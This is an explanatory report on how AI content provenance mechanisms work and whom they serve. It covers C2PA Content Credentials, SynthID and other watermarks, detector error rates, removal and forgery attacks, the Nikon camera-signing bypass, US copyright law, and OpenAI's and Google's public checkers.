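# Whose interest an AI provenance mechanism serves, and how that changes its design

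## What a provenance mechanism does and whom it can serve

A provenance mechanism is any technical means of recording or revealing where content came from: which AI system generated it, which person made it, or which works a model learned from before generating it. Such mechanisms are older than generative AI. Phones and cameras have long written the time, place and exposure settings into image files. Apple's iTunes Store, which opened in 2003, put the buyer's name, email address or account number into the songs it sold, so that a leaked file could be traced to a customer (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Watermarking Should Align Stakeholders’ Incentives for Practical Adoption*). Since 2022, when products such as ChatGPT brought generative AI to the public, AI companies, camera makers, news organisations and lawmakers have taken up provenance, mostly to tell AI-made content from everything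 else. The groups who might benefit want different things from it. Viewers want to avoid deception, creators want credit or payment, and AI developers want clean training data, legal protection, or proof that a rival copied them.

According to PetaPixel's *Photographer Has Two Sets of Photos Falsely Accused of Being Fake* (2026), people falsely claimed on the same day that two sets of photographs by Randy Dible, a San Diego photographer, were fake. One set showed a pair of wild flamingos and the other showed surf breaking in front of the city skyline. A viewer who comes across a flamingo picture wants to know whether AI made it. Dible wants to know whether copies of it still carry his name and whether the people who use it will pay. A company that collects images to train an image generator wants to know whether it may use this one. If the picture were fake and harmful, the company would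 also want to know whether its own system had produced it, because it might be held responsible.

### Four techniques

Signed metadata is information attached to a file with a cryptographic signature, so that software can detect any later change to either. The open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its records, known publicly as Content Credentials, can hold more information than any other technique, including the camera or AI tool, the time, each edit and, if the creator wishes, a name and a statement on whether AI companies may train on the work. A valid signature shows that a particular signer vouched for the file and that neither the file nor the record has changed since. It does not show that the record is accurate, because a signer can lie, although *From Forensics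 to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarks as a tool of AI oversight, credits it with doing so. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes an attacker who takes a screen capture of an AI-generated image, signs it with a certificate stolen from somebody's device and adds the statement that a camera took it. Even an honest record may not settle who should be paid, because the name displayed is often that of whoever exported the file and not of the rights owner, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions*.

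A watermark is a signal hidden in the content, in pixels, sound or word choice, which a detector can find, usually with a secret value called the key. (Visible watermarks, such as a logo across a picture, need no detector, and novices can remove them.) A good image watermark can survive cropping, colour changes and screenshots because the signal is in the pixels. Watermarks hold little data, though. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a variant of Google DeepMind's image watermark that holds 136 bits, or 17 bytes, in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. That is enough for a serial number but not for a caption and a history of edits. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watermarking*, a study of American and European policy documents, that text usually has room for only a few bits. Designers therefore often use a watermark as a pointer to a fuller record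 stored elsewhere. A detected watermark shows, with some chance of error, that the content or an earlier version of it passed through the marking software, but not what anyone did to the content afterwards.

In fingerprinting, the operator computes a compact description of each item, stores it in a database, and later compares unknown files with the stored descriptions. This adds nothing to the content, so a copyist has nothing to strip out. YouTube's Content ID finds copyrighted material this way, and an AI company that does the same with everything its model produces is keeping a log of its output. A match shows only that a very similar item is in the database, not who made it first, and a missing match shows even less. The database also costs money to keep, and accidental matches become more common as it grows, so Gowal and colleagues suggest storing generated content only for a set period.

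Forensic detection uses only the traits of the content to estimate whether AI made it. It needs no one's cooperation, so it is the last resort when an AI maker adds no marks. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors reach about 95 percent accuracy on images and videos from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research that puts the precision of off-the-shelf image detectors below 70 percent on hard test sets, and other work in which attacks cut the share of deepfakes caught to below 30 percent in some cases. Even a perfect detector of AI content would not show which company's model made it. Text is harder to judge than images or video. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of text detection, points out that some people write like a model, and that a writer can revise heavily AI-assisted prose until it resembles ordinary human writing.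 No detector can recover the history of such a document from the finished text.

### The false positive rate

Watermark detectors and forensic detectors both produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. For a watermark detector, the false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it wrongly reports as marked, and the true positive rate is the share of marked content that it catches. For a forensic detector, the false positive rate is the share of human-made content that it wrongly reports as AI-made. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

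Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Whether that is low enough depends on how common marked content is. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, 10,000 of them marked, with a detector that catches 95 percent of marked pictures. The detector flags 9,500 marked pictures and 990 unmarked ones, so about one flag in eleven is false. If only 1,000 of the million are marked, it flags 950 marked pictures and 999 unmarked ones, so more than half of its flags are false.

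The operator of a watermark can choose in advance how often the detector flags unmarked pictures, because the same party controls both the marking and the detecting. In the procedure Gowal and colleagues describe, the operator runs the detector on a large set of *n* pictures known to be unmarked and keeps the scores. For a new picture, the operator counts how many of the stored scores are at least as high as its own, adds one, and divides by *n* + 1. If the detector reports a mark only when the result is 0.001 or less, at most 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures will trigger it. This guarantee holds only if the pictures people submit resemble the original *n*. A second test against marked pictures allows the detector to abstain when the evidence is unclear.

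A forensic detector has no comparable advantage, because its makers control neither the next image generator nor the next camera. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* reports on a May 2026 audit of five leading detectors by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Three of the detectors wrongly flagged real news photographs as AI-made, collectively 13.3 percent of the time, and one was wrong on 40 percent of authentic images. Young and colleagues add that as a detector improves, people trust it more and its remaining errors do more damage.

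### Threat models and failures

Those rates describe ordinary content, but some people will try to make a mechanism fail. A threat model describes what such an attacker wants, knows and can do. For instance, it specifies whether the attacker has the detector's full code or can only submit pictures and read the answers, and whether the attacker can see the same picture with and without its mark. Who the attacker is depends largely on whom the mechanism serves. A mechanism for viewers has to withstand people who post deceptive pictures, and one for creators has to withstand people who repost a work without its author's name. A mechanism for a developer has to withstand, among others, rivals that train on its model's output and anyone who wants to blame it for a picture that its model never made.

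Removal means destroying a mark, whether by attack or by accident. Taking a screenshot is enough to remove signed metadata. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but an attacker may be able to erase one by having another image generator redraw the picture almost unchanged, and Young and colleagues cite methods that remove image and audio watermarks almost perfectly with minimal loss of quality. Fernandez, Level and Furon argue in *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking* that robustness is "not truly problematic", and that the neglected questions are how far to trust a detector's results and how to make different companies' systems work together. Their claim about robustness is easier to accept for a mark that only has to survive everyday handling than for one meant to stop a determined deceiver.

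Who loses when a mark is removed depends on what the mark recorded. If someone strips an "AI-made" mark from a fabricated flamingo image, viewers lose a warning. If someone strips Dible's name from the genuine flamingo photo, viewers lose very little, because the flamingos are still real, but Dible loses the credit and perhaps a fee. A developer who uses text watermarks to keep its own model's output out of the next training set may hardly mind removal. Liu and colleagues suggest that people's edits to generated text, which tend to weaken the mark, may also make the text better training material.

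Forgery is placing a mark on content that should not carry it. Fábrega and colleagues warn that the vast majority of existing mechanisms allow it, because an attacker with enough marked samples can learn to reproduce the mark on anything. An attacker could, for example, put an AI company's watermark on an offensive picture that its model never generated. With most watermarks, a dishonest company can also take any existing picture, construct a key that fits it, and claim the picture as its own output.

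False accusation, the verdict that a genuine work is AI-made, can result from a detector's error, a forged mark, or human judgment alone. PhotoWorkout reports that a contest disqualified an Australian photographer because the judges found a real iPhone picture "a little AI-ish". Young and colleagues describe an attack that requires no false record. The attacker opens a real photograph in an AI editor and makes a trivial change, and the editor correctly signs a record that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform then reduces that record to an "AI" label, the label discredits a real event. The attack fails if the platform shows viewers the original and the region that changed.

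Metadata can be lost without an attack, because some social media sites and many publishing systems drop it during upload. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from the news industry's technical standards body, describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design" because many tools have legitimate reasons to remove it. A watermark or fingerprint can be used to find a stored copy of the record. But if the site has also resized the picture, the file no longer matches the record exactly, and Young and colleagues advise against presenting such a result to the public as certain.

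A provenance mechanism fails most simply when AI makers or users don't take part. Some AI makers add no marks, and anyone can download an open model and run it at home. Fábrega and colleagues know of no watermark for open models that a user cannot trivially remove.

A mark can be absent for so many reasons that a missing one proves nothing about a picture. Whether it ever could is disputed. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that it does not intend to create a two-tier system in which unmarked media are always less trusted. IPTC hopes that the absence of a record will one day be enough to signal that content may not be trustworthy. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* says this would require provenance on every item, synthetic or not, and hosts everywhere that preserve it. Even without universal adoption, growing use of credentials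 could hurt honest people who lack the equipment. Young and colleagues give the example of citizens who film atrocities.

### Five design choices

The builders of any provenance mechanism have to settle the same five matters.

- What the mark says. It may be a single bit ("made by this AI"), an account number or a full signed history. More detail helps with credit and payment, but it takes up room, which watermarks lack, and it can expose people. One of C2PA's own examples is a human rights defender who films police violence and whose identity has to be edited out of the record before the footage goes to court.

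- Who adds it. The candidates are the AI provider, the user, the camera maker and the publisher. Of the 43 bills and laws that Fábrega and colleagues analysed, 26 put a duty to disclose on the users of AI tools and 14 on the providers of models. Users are numerous and hard to police. Providers are fewer, but they can mark only what their own systems produce.

- Whether it is on by default. C2PA is opt-in, while Google watermarks all of its AI-generated imagery. Gowal and colleagues think that watermarks can help against misinformation only if companies apply them that consistently. An opt-in scheme suits a photographer who wants credit and has a reason to switch it on. Someone making a deepfake has none.

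- Who can check it. A detector may be open to everyone, to selected partners such as journalists, or only to the company that built it. Viewers need an open one, but an attacker can also use it, changing a picture little by little until the answer flips. A closed detector avoids this and asks outsiders to trust its operator, who could give a wrong answer without their knowing.

- Which errors the builders tolerate. When a mechanism passes judgment on strangers' photographs, every false positive can mean an accusation like the ones Dible faced, so its builders may prefer to miss a good deal of AI-made content. A developer cleaning a training set can afford the opposite, because discarding some human writing by mistake accuses nobody.

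## Content Credentials as credit for photographers and artists

C2PA designed Content Credentials for several groups. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* lists recognition for creators, disclosure of AI-made content and control over AI training as uses of the same records. Camera makers have mostly had news organisations in mind. Nikon said in 2025 that its signing service was mainly for media organisations and for creators whose work has to be especially trustworthy. Canon (2026) launched its own service for newsrooms after Reuters tested the cameras. A newspaper mainly needs to show that a picture is genuine, which is only part of what a photographer like Dible wants.

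### From the camera to the reader

In version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2026), each record, or manifest, has three parts. An assertion is a single statement about the file, such as what camera model took the picture or that somebody cropped it. The claim lists the assertions, and the claim signature is a digital signature on that list.

Suppose Dible had photographed his flamingos with a camera that supports the standard, edited the picture on his computer and sold it to a newspaper. When he presses the shutter, the camera computes a hash of the picture file. A hash is a short string of data (32 bytes with SHA-256) that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The camera leaves out the part of the file where the record will sit, because a file cannot contain a hash of its own finished contents. It stores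 the hash as an assertion, beside others that hold the camera settings, the GPS location and a thumbnail.

The camera then hashes every assertion, writes those hashes into the claim and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce it. One signature therefore protects the whole record. If someone changes the location, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they update the hash too, the signature is no longer valid. If they change the pixels, the file no longer matches its recorded hash.

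To give readers reason to believe that the key belongs to a real camera, the record includes a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software makers. A validator, the program that checks a record, counts it as "valid" if it is intact and the signature is good, and as "trusted" only if the certificate also leads back to an authority on one of the validator's lists. A time-stamping service can add its own signature so that people can still check the record after the certificate expires.

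Next, Dible crops and brightens the picture. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches the file. The editing program keeps the camera's record, adds a new one with the two edits and a fresh hash, and signs it. When the newspaper shrinks the picture for its website, its publishing system adds a third record. The newspaper may also delete some assertions from the earlier records, such as the location. The file keeps a note of what kind of information was removed, and the rules forbid deleting the list of edits or the hash.

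The reader's validator can compare only the newest hash with the picture on the screen. It can confirm that the camera's record is intact, but it can't check that record against the original pixels because they are gone. To believe that Dible only cropped and brightened, the reader has to trust the editing program's signature and perhaps look at the camera's thumbnail. Few readers will look that closely. C2PA recommends four levels of detail, the first showing only that a record exists and has passed its checks.

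Every signature in this example belongs to a machine or a program, and Dible's name appears nowhere. Early versions of the standard let records identify the people involved. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed that feature from the core standard and introduced the trust list for hardware and software. A signing program can still pass on a name that somebody types in, but it records the name as a "gathered" assertion, which the signer does not vouch for. The core standard therefore gives viewers much of what they need to tell whether an image came from a camera and what has happened to it since, but leaves the photographer's credit to an optional extra.

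### Adding a name

The identity assertion adds a signature that identifies the photographer. *Identity Assertion* (2024), from the Creator Assertions Working Group, now part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes how it works. The software gathers the assertions that the photographer wants to stand behind, always including the hash of the picture, and whoever holds the photographer's digital credential signs that list with a separate key. The result goes into the record as another assertion, and the camera or editing program signs the whole record as usual. A reader can then rely on two independent signatures, one for the file's history and one for the person.

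Several people can each sign their own contribution to a work. In one of the working group's examples, a photojournalist signs her pictures, her photo editor signs his changes, and the news organisation adds its name. In another, which is closer to what most artists hope for, a digital artist named Charlie finds that one of their designs has gone viral without their name on it, and from then on links their name, social media accounts and copyright information to every new work.

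How much to trust a credited name depends on who checked it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* explains that an organisation such as a publisher can sign with its own certificate, while an individual relies on a third party, called an aggregator, to collect and verify evidence of identity. The aggregator matters because a valid signature shows only that somebody controls a digital identifier, and anyone can create one. For that reason, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, its software library treats every such issuer as untrusted unless it is on an explicit list. This part of the system is unfinished. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026) reports that the working group approved version 1.3 of its specifications that summer, was still settling how software should look up a trustworthy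 issuer in a registry, and had just split its definition of "creator" into "content creator" and "asset creator".

Adobe's Content Authenticity app, which opened as a public beta in 2025, is the easiest way for an individual to use Content Credentials. A photographer can attach either a name verified by LinkedIn or the name on an Adobe account, and viewers can see which it is. Photographers can also connect social media accounts by logging into them. Pia Blumenthal, who leads the design work and co-chairs C2PA's user experience group, told Adobe Design's *Behind the design* that the aim was to help creators keep control of their content. The drawback is that neither Photoshop nor Lightroom can add the verified name, according to Adobe's *Manage Preferences*, updated in March 2026. A photographer who works in those programs has to take each finished picture through the separate app.

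### The "do not train" preference

The same app has a checkbox that lets creators ask AI companies not to train on a work. The request is recorded as another assertion, of a type that can mark training as allowed, constrained or not allowed. C2PA removed this type of assertion from the core standard in version 2.0, and the Creator Assertions Working Group now maintains it.

The cryptography does not stop a crawler from copying the picture, so a preference against AI training works only if a developer reads the record and leaves the picture out of the training set. Adobe names only its own Firefly models as supporting the preference, and says it is trying to persuade other companies to do the same. PetaPixel's *Why Photographers Should Care About the New Content Authenticity App* (2025) quotes Adobe as saying that it trains Firefly only on content it has permission to use. So the one developer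 known to honour the preference would not, by its own account, have scraped the picture anyway.

Publishers have not taken it up either. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*, a running count, finds the assertion on one of 502 publishers' websites. That site is IPTC's own, and four of its images carry the assertion. In its advice to publishers on opting out of AI training, IPTC (2025) puts the signed assertion eighth, after blocking AI crawlers with a firewall and naming them in the site's robots.txt file. A publisher has reason to prefer a firewall, which can stop a crawler it recognises even if the crawler's owner ignores opt-out requests.

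There is a decent argument for storing a creator's preference about AI training in the image file itself. *How do data owners say no?* (2025), a study of web-scraped image-and-text datasets used to train vision-language models, finds that refusals take many different forms and that websites often deliver images through outside cloud providers, which makes it hard to trace a picture back to an owner who said no. A signed preference inside the file avoids the tracing problem, but it is lost as soon as someone saves the picture without its metadata. An entry in a central registry is not lost this way, and registries have had more success with developers. The advocacy group TCAI reports that Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, agreed to honour a "Do Not Train" registry run by the start-up Spawning.

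A refusal can have legal force in the European Union, where copyright law lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right in an appropriate manner, such as in machine-readable form. A signed preference is machine-readable, but a developer might argue that it is not an appropriate manner because almost nobody reads the signal.

### Stripped credit, false authors and a pug

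Digital signatures are a poor defence against people who repost a picture without its author's name. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out that a digital signature should break when someone alters the content, while an AI watermark should survive. A mark that breaks is useful to viewers worried about tampering, but a photographer whose picture has been cropped, shrunk and reposted needs one that survives. C2PA's remedy is a watermark or fingerprint that leads back to a stored record, which restores the credit only if the site showing the picture checks for it.

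A thief can also sign the picture as its author. Suppose somebody downloads an unsigned flamingo picture by Dible, opens it in a signing app and attaches a name that LinkedIn has verified. Every check succeeds, because the name does belong to the person who signed. The Creator Assertions Working Group warns against reading an identity assertion as a sign of ownership, since people often transfer rights outside the digital world. A time stamp favors whoever signed first, which could be the thief, since most pictures now online are unsigned. Dible's best evidence would be a record from the camera, attached to a full-size original that the thief does not have. Without that, his main comfort is that the thief signed with a real name and can be held responsible for the false claim.

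Camera records are in turn reliable only if the camera's signing can't be bypassed. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III on 27 August 2025, and within about a week a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found a way to bypass it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he used the multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one. He first got the camera to sign a picture from another camera that lacked the signing feature. Later he generated an image of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's file format, inserted the data into a file from a second Z6 III and ran it through the multiple exposure mode. This produced an exact copy of the AI image with a valid Nikon signature.

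Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued, telling customers that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This did not stop the fakes, because cameras that their owners never reconnected to Nikon's online service could go on signing, and the public validators did not check by default whether an issuer had revoked a certificate. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed it, and he asked the maintainers of a widely used validator to make it the default. Revoking every certificate was the right decision for viewers, but honest owners lost the credentials on every genuine picture they had signed, because nobody could tell those pictures from forgeries.

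The position paper *On-Device Watermarking* argues that the industry should stop trying to mark AI images and instead mark real ones inside the camera. It compares the idea to the certificates that secure websites. The Nikon case does not refute the argument, since a firmware update can fix a security flaw, but camera and website certificates are both of little use if nobody checks whether the issuer has withdrawn them.

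Even a camera that works as intended will sign a photograph of a staged scene or a computer screen, so a signature is weaker evidence than people may assume. Canon warns that the capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong. Canon also charges to activate the signing feature, so a missing signature may mean only that the photographer did not pay for it.

### Sources and activists

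Putting a name on a picture can endanger some people. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, raised this problem before C2PA existed. Its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* warned that tools for authenticating footage could help governments track the people who film, and that witnesses who dare not use such tools might not be believed. WITNESS later worked on threats and harms within C2PA. Its director, Sam Gregory, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that provenance should show how someone made a piece of media without requiring them to reveal who they are.

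Identity is optional under the C2PA standard. Its design goals include giving people control over their own information, it urges software makers to let creators leave data out, and its core no longer includes human identity. People can also delete an identity later, as a human rights defender who filmed police violence might do.

The reply is weaker in practice. Deleting a name from the published copy doesn't remove it from the original on a phone that the police have seized. Other details can also identify someone. C2PA's own example of a photograph's record includes the GPS location, and a place and time may be enough to identify the photographer. Products can also make identity less optional than the standard does. Adobe requires anyone who selects the "do not train" preference to include a verified identity or at least one social media account, which it justifies as supporting "transparency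 and responsible use". An illustrator who works anonymously therefore has to choose between anonymity and the preference. The rule presumably makes it harder for people to attach preferences to work that isn't theirs, but it disadvantages the people WITNESS was worried about.

### Section 1202 and the COPIED Act

Content Credentials cannot stop anyone from removing a creator's name, so creators have looked to the law. Section 1202 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects "copyright management information", which covers a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms for using it. A name or a training preference in a Content Credential seems to qualify. The section forbids intentionally removing this information without authority, or distributing copies knowing that it has been removed. Courts can award between $2,500 and $25,000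 for each violation.

*Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a law review note on generative AI, summarises the section as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy this information too. But claimants must also show that whoever removed the information knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), property photographers sued a company whose software dropped the metadata from their pictures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against them because they had no evidence that the company knew this would lead to infringement. A social network that loses Content Credentials while resizing pictures could use the same defence.

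The leading case against AI companies, *Doe v. GitHub*, is about code. Anonymous programmers complained that Copilot, a coding assistant, reproduced their open-source code without the licences and names attached to it. The trial judge threw out the section 1202 claims because the output was not identical to the original code, and the programmers appealed. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page that follows the case, the question for the Ninth Circuit was whether the section contains such an "identicality" requirement. STM, an association of academic publishers, joined the Authors Guild and others in arguing that it does not, and that the requirement would severely weaken the protection of text, which is easy to alter slightly.

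The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* lost on 16 September 2026. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomed the court's refusal to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability, and CCIA, in the headline of *Doe v. Github* (2026), credited the court with saving AI training. Both groups had filed briefs on the winning side, so their enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat. Still, image generators rarely reproduce a picture exactly, so a photographer who complains that a generator produced something very close to her work without her name probably has little hope under section 1202 in California.

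Other claimants focus on the removal of names and notices when a company prepares works for training. They must first show that their work was in the training set, which is hard. Judges have disagreed about the rest of the claim. In New York, a judge allowed the news site The Intercept to pursue such a claim against OpenAI. In California, a judge rejected one brought by book authors against Meta in 2025, reasoning that if the training was fair use, the removal could not have hidden any infringement. A California judge has also dismissed a proposed class action in which a 3D artist accused Meta of removing copyright information from art used for training, although the artist may amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

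The COPIED Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give creators a much stronger claim. It asks the federal standards agency, NIST, to develop standards for provenance records and for detecting AI-made content. It would forbid people to tamper with a record in order to deceive, and forbid companies to knowingly train AI on creative or journalistic work that has a record, or has lost one, without the owner's consent. Owners could sue over either violation. Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the bill in July 2024 and again in April 2025, when it went to the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

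The bill therefore uses the same record to help the public recognise deepfakes and to give creators a right to refuse AI training on their work. A ban on tampering with the record helps both groups. But the public benefits most when as much content as possible has a record, while only creators whose work has had one at some point get the right to refuse. A photographer who leaves credentials off a picture to protect the person in it would gain no right to keep that picture out of a training set.

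## Marks on AI-generated images and a checker for the public

A mechanism that protects viewers has to mark pictures automatically, before they reach anyone who might misuse them, whereas one that gives photographers credit can be opt-in. Google uses SynthID, a family of invisible watermarks that Google DeepMind (2023) introduced for images and later extended to audio, video and text. Google's image generators add the mark without asking the user, and since October 2026 anyone with an account can check a file for it. Google's competitor OpenAI adopted the same watermark in May 2026.

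### Adding the mark after generation

A company can build a watermark into the process that generates a picture or add it to the finished picture. SynthID adds it to the finished picture, and Gowal and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for this. Google runs many image and video models and keeps replacing them, and if the mark depended on a model's inner workings, each model would need its own detector. A mark added afterwards works with any model, and engineers can update it or switch it off without changing the generator, but it always changes the picture a little.

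Two neural networks do the work. The encoder takes a picture *x* and returns an almost identical picture *f*(*x*). The detector *g* takes any picture and scores how likely it is to carry the mark. Engineers train the two together, and during training they alter the pictures at random, as a phone or a website might, by cropping, compressing or brightening them. If *τ* is one such alteration, training looks for the encoder and detector that make this sum as small as possible on average:

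ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), unmarked), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the detector for missing the mark in an altered picture, and the second for reporting a mark that isn't there. The condition keeps *d*, the difference a person would perceive between the original and the marked picture, below a limit *ε*. A higher limit makes the mark easier for the detector to find and also easier for people to see.

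Gowal and colleagues treat reading the payload and detecting the mark as separate problems. They tested SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to other companies, and after the harshest alterations the software read 98.07 percent of the payload's bits correctly. The payload has 136 bits, so on average two or three were wrong in each picture. One wrong bit can turn one customer's number into another's, unless the designers use some of the bits to correct errors. Detection is much more reliable, and most viewers only want to know whether there is a mark.

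### Quality and robustness

Google ran the published tests on its own watermark, SynthID-O, and compared it with seven others at their default settings. Automatic measures of picture quality missed flaws that people could see, so the researchers relied on human judges. Team members looked at the original and marked pictures side by side and guessed which was which, and the team aimed for a result close to chance. For the published comparison, outside raters looked at one picture at a time and reported visible flaws, with 10,000 ratings for each watermark. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws, and StegaStamp, an older watermark that withstands noise and compression extremely well, added the most.

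Logos, sparse sketches and areas of nearly uniform colour have little room for a hidden signal. Gowal and colleagues say an operator can choose not to mark the hardest images. That is sensible for image quality, but a plain AI-made logo might then pass a check because nobody marked it.

To measure robustness, the researchers applied 30 kinds of alteration to 10,000 photographs, with every detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. When the alterations varied randomly in strength, SynthID-O detected 99.98 percent of marked pictures and the best competing detector 90.62 percent. When every alteration was at its most severe, they detected 99.72 and 83.37 percent. The gap was widest for severe combinations of alterations, where SynthID-O detected 98.06 percent and the best competing detector 55.96 percent.

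These figures cover everyday handling. The researchers limited the alterations to those that left the picture looking reasonable and showing the same thing. They tested the partner variant, which may not be the version in Google's products. Outside tests are few and small. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

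Robustness varies between watermarks. In July 2026 Meta released a public checker for its own mark, Content Seal. Reuters generated 40 images with Meta's new model, and the checker verified all of them. After Reuters cropped the images to between a third and a half of their size, the checker failed on 55 percent, according to the report in GDN Online. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. But people often crop pictures before posting them, so a mark that viewers rely on has to survive cropping.

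### Attackers

A determined attacker is harder to defend against than cropping. Gowal and colleagues consider two main aims, removing the mark and forging it, and both harm viewers. Other attackers try to steal the detector or its secrets, or to change the mark's payload, usually as a step towards one of those aims.

An attacker's chance of success depends on what they have access to. Someone who has the full detector can search for tiny changes that defeat it. Someone who can only submit pictures and see the results has to make many attempts or train an imitation of the detector. Having copies of the same picture with and without the mark makes every attack easier. Google's own users never see the unmarked version, but a company that licenses SynthID does, so each new partner adds some risk.

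The researchers think perfect security is impossible, so they aim to make attacks by outsiders impractical at scale. The encoder adapts each mark to the picture, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. The same request with the same random starting point should always produce the same marked picture, because an attacker could otherwise compare two versions to find the pattern. To guard against forgery, an operator can also require that a picture match the stored fingerprint of one its model generated.

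Google can improve the detector at any time, but it cannot change the marks on pictures that people have already downloaded. A weakness in the encoder therefore remains in those pictures, and Gowal and colleagues give priority to threats that only the encoder can address.

### Why OpenAI uses metadata and a watermark

OpenAI first relied on signed metadata, adding Content Credentials to images from DALL·E 3 in 2024 and later to output from its newer image and video tools. In 2024 it also previewed a forensic detector for its own images, but Gowal and colleagues considered the detector fragile. On 19 May 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers.

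OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses both metadata and a watermark because metadata holds more information but a watermark is more likely to survive. With both, a viewer gets the details while the file is intact, and probably still learns that the picture came from OpenAI after the metadata is lost. European rules now push AI providers towards the same combination.

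OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to audio from its tools on 31 July 2026, but its help page lists no signed metadata for audio files. Someone who checks a clip can therefore learn less about it than about an image with its metadata intact.

### What OpenAI's checker returns

The checker is a public web page that accepts an image, a sound file or a PDF. It looks for OpenAI's signals and no one else's. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for the developer version, sets out the possible results. The software reports on the signed record and the watermark separately. It counts the record as detected only if the record is intact, names OpenAI as its issuer and includes a statement that AI generated the content. Applied to six different pictures, the rules work out like this:

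| Picture | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| A new picture, downloaded from ChatGPT | Detected, with OpenAI as issuer and usually the model and time | Detected |
| A screenshot of that picture | Not detected, no record present | Probably detected |
| An OpenAI picture from 2025, in its original file | Detected | Not detected, because it predates the watermark |
| A new ChatGPT picture whose record somebody has tampered with | Not detected, record invalid | Detected if the mark survives |
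| A photograph signed by a camera | Not detected, though the result can name the other issuer | Not detected |
| A picture from another company's AI | Not detected | Not detected |

A positive result means that the picture passed through OpenAI's tools, which could have generated all of it or only exported it. It does not show that the picture is misleading, and OpenAI warns users not to infer from it who made the picture. Viewers can decide how far to trust a picture without knowing who made it, so the scheme can leave out the creator's identity. It therefore does not help creators who want credit.

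Even so, a positive result can be useful. *AI image (mis)labelling* (Liberman, 2026) quotes a news report that Reuters had found an OpenAI watermark in a badly labelled map from a presentation. Readers could already see that the labels were wrong, and the watermark offered an explanation of how they got that way.

When the checker finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, because a mark can be missing for many reasons. Besides lost metadata and weakened watermarks, OpenAI lists images that are too old, products that add no marks, and audio clips that are too short.

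A negative result is weak evidence that a picture is not AI-made. Suppose half of the suspicious pictures that reach a newsroom are AI-made, and the checker can identify one in five of those. Out of 100 pictures, it identifies 10. Of the other 90, 40 are AI-made, so a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. Many people who read "no AI found" on the checker's page would think the chance was close to zero.

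### Google's portal and the other companies' marks

Google's *SynthID Detector* began in May 2025 as a portal for early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. The general public first got access through the Gemini app, where users could upload a file and ask whether AI had made it. In May 2026 Google began adding the same feature to Search and Chrome. Google opened the portal itself to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

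The portal returns either "detected" or "not detected", and for video and audio it shows which segments carry the signal. Google says that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI, and that in very rare cases the detector reports a mark on content that never had one (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Like OpenAI's checker, the portal does not distinguish a picture that AI made from one that AI edited. Google's sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*).

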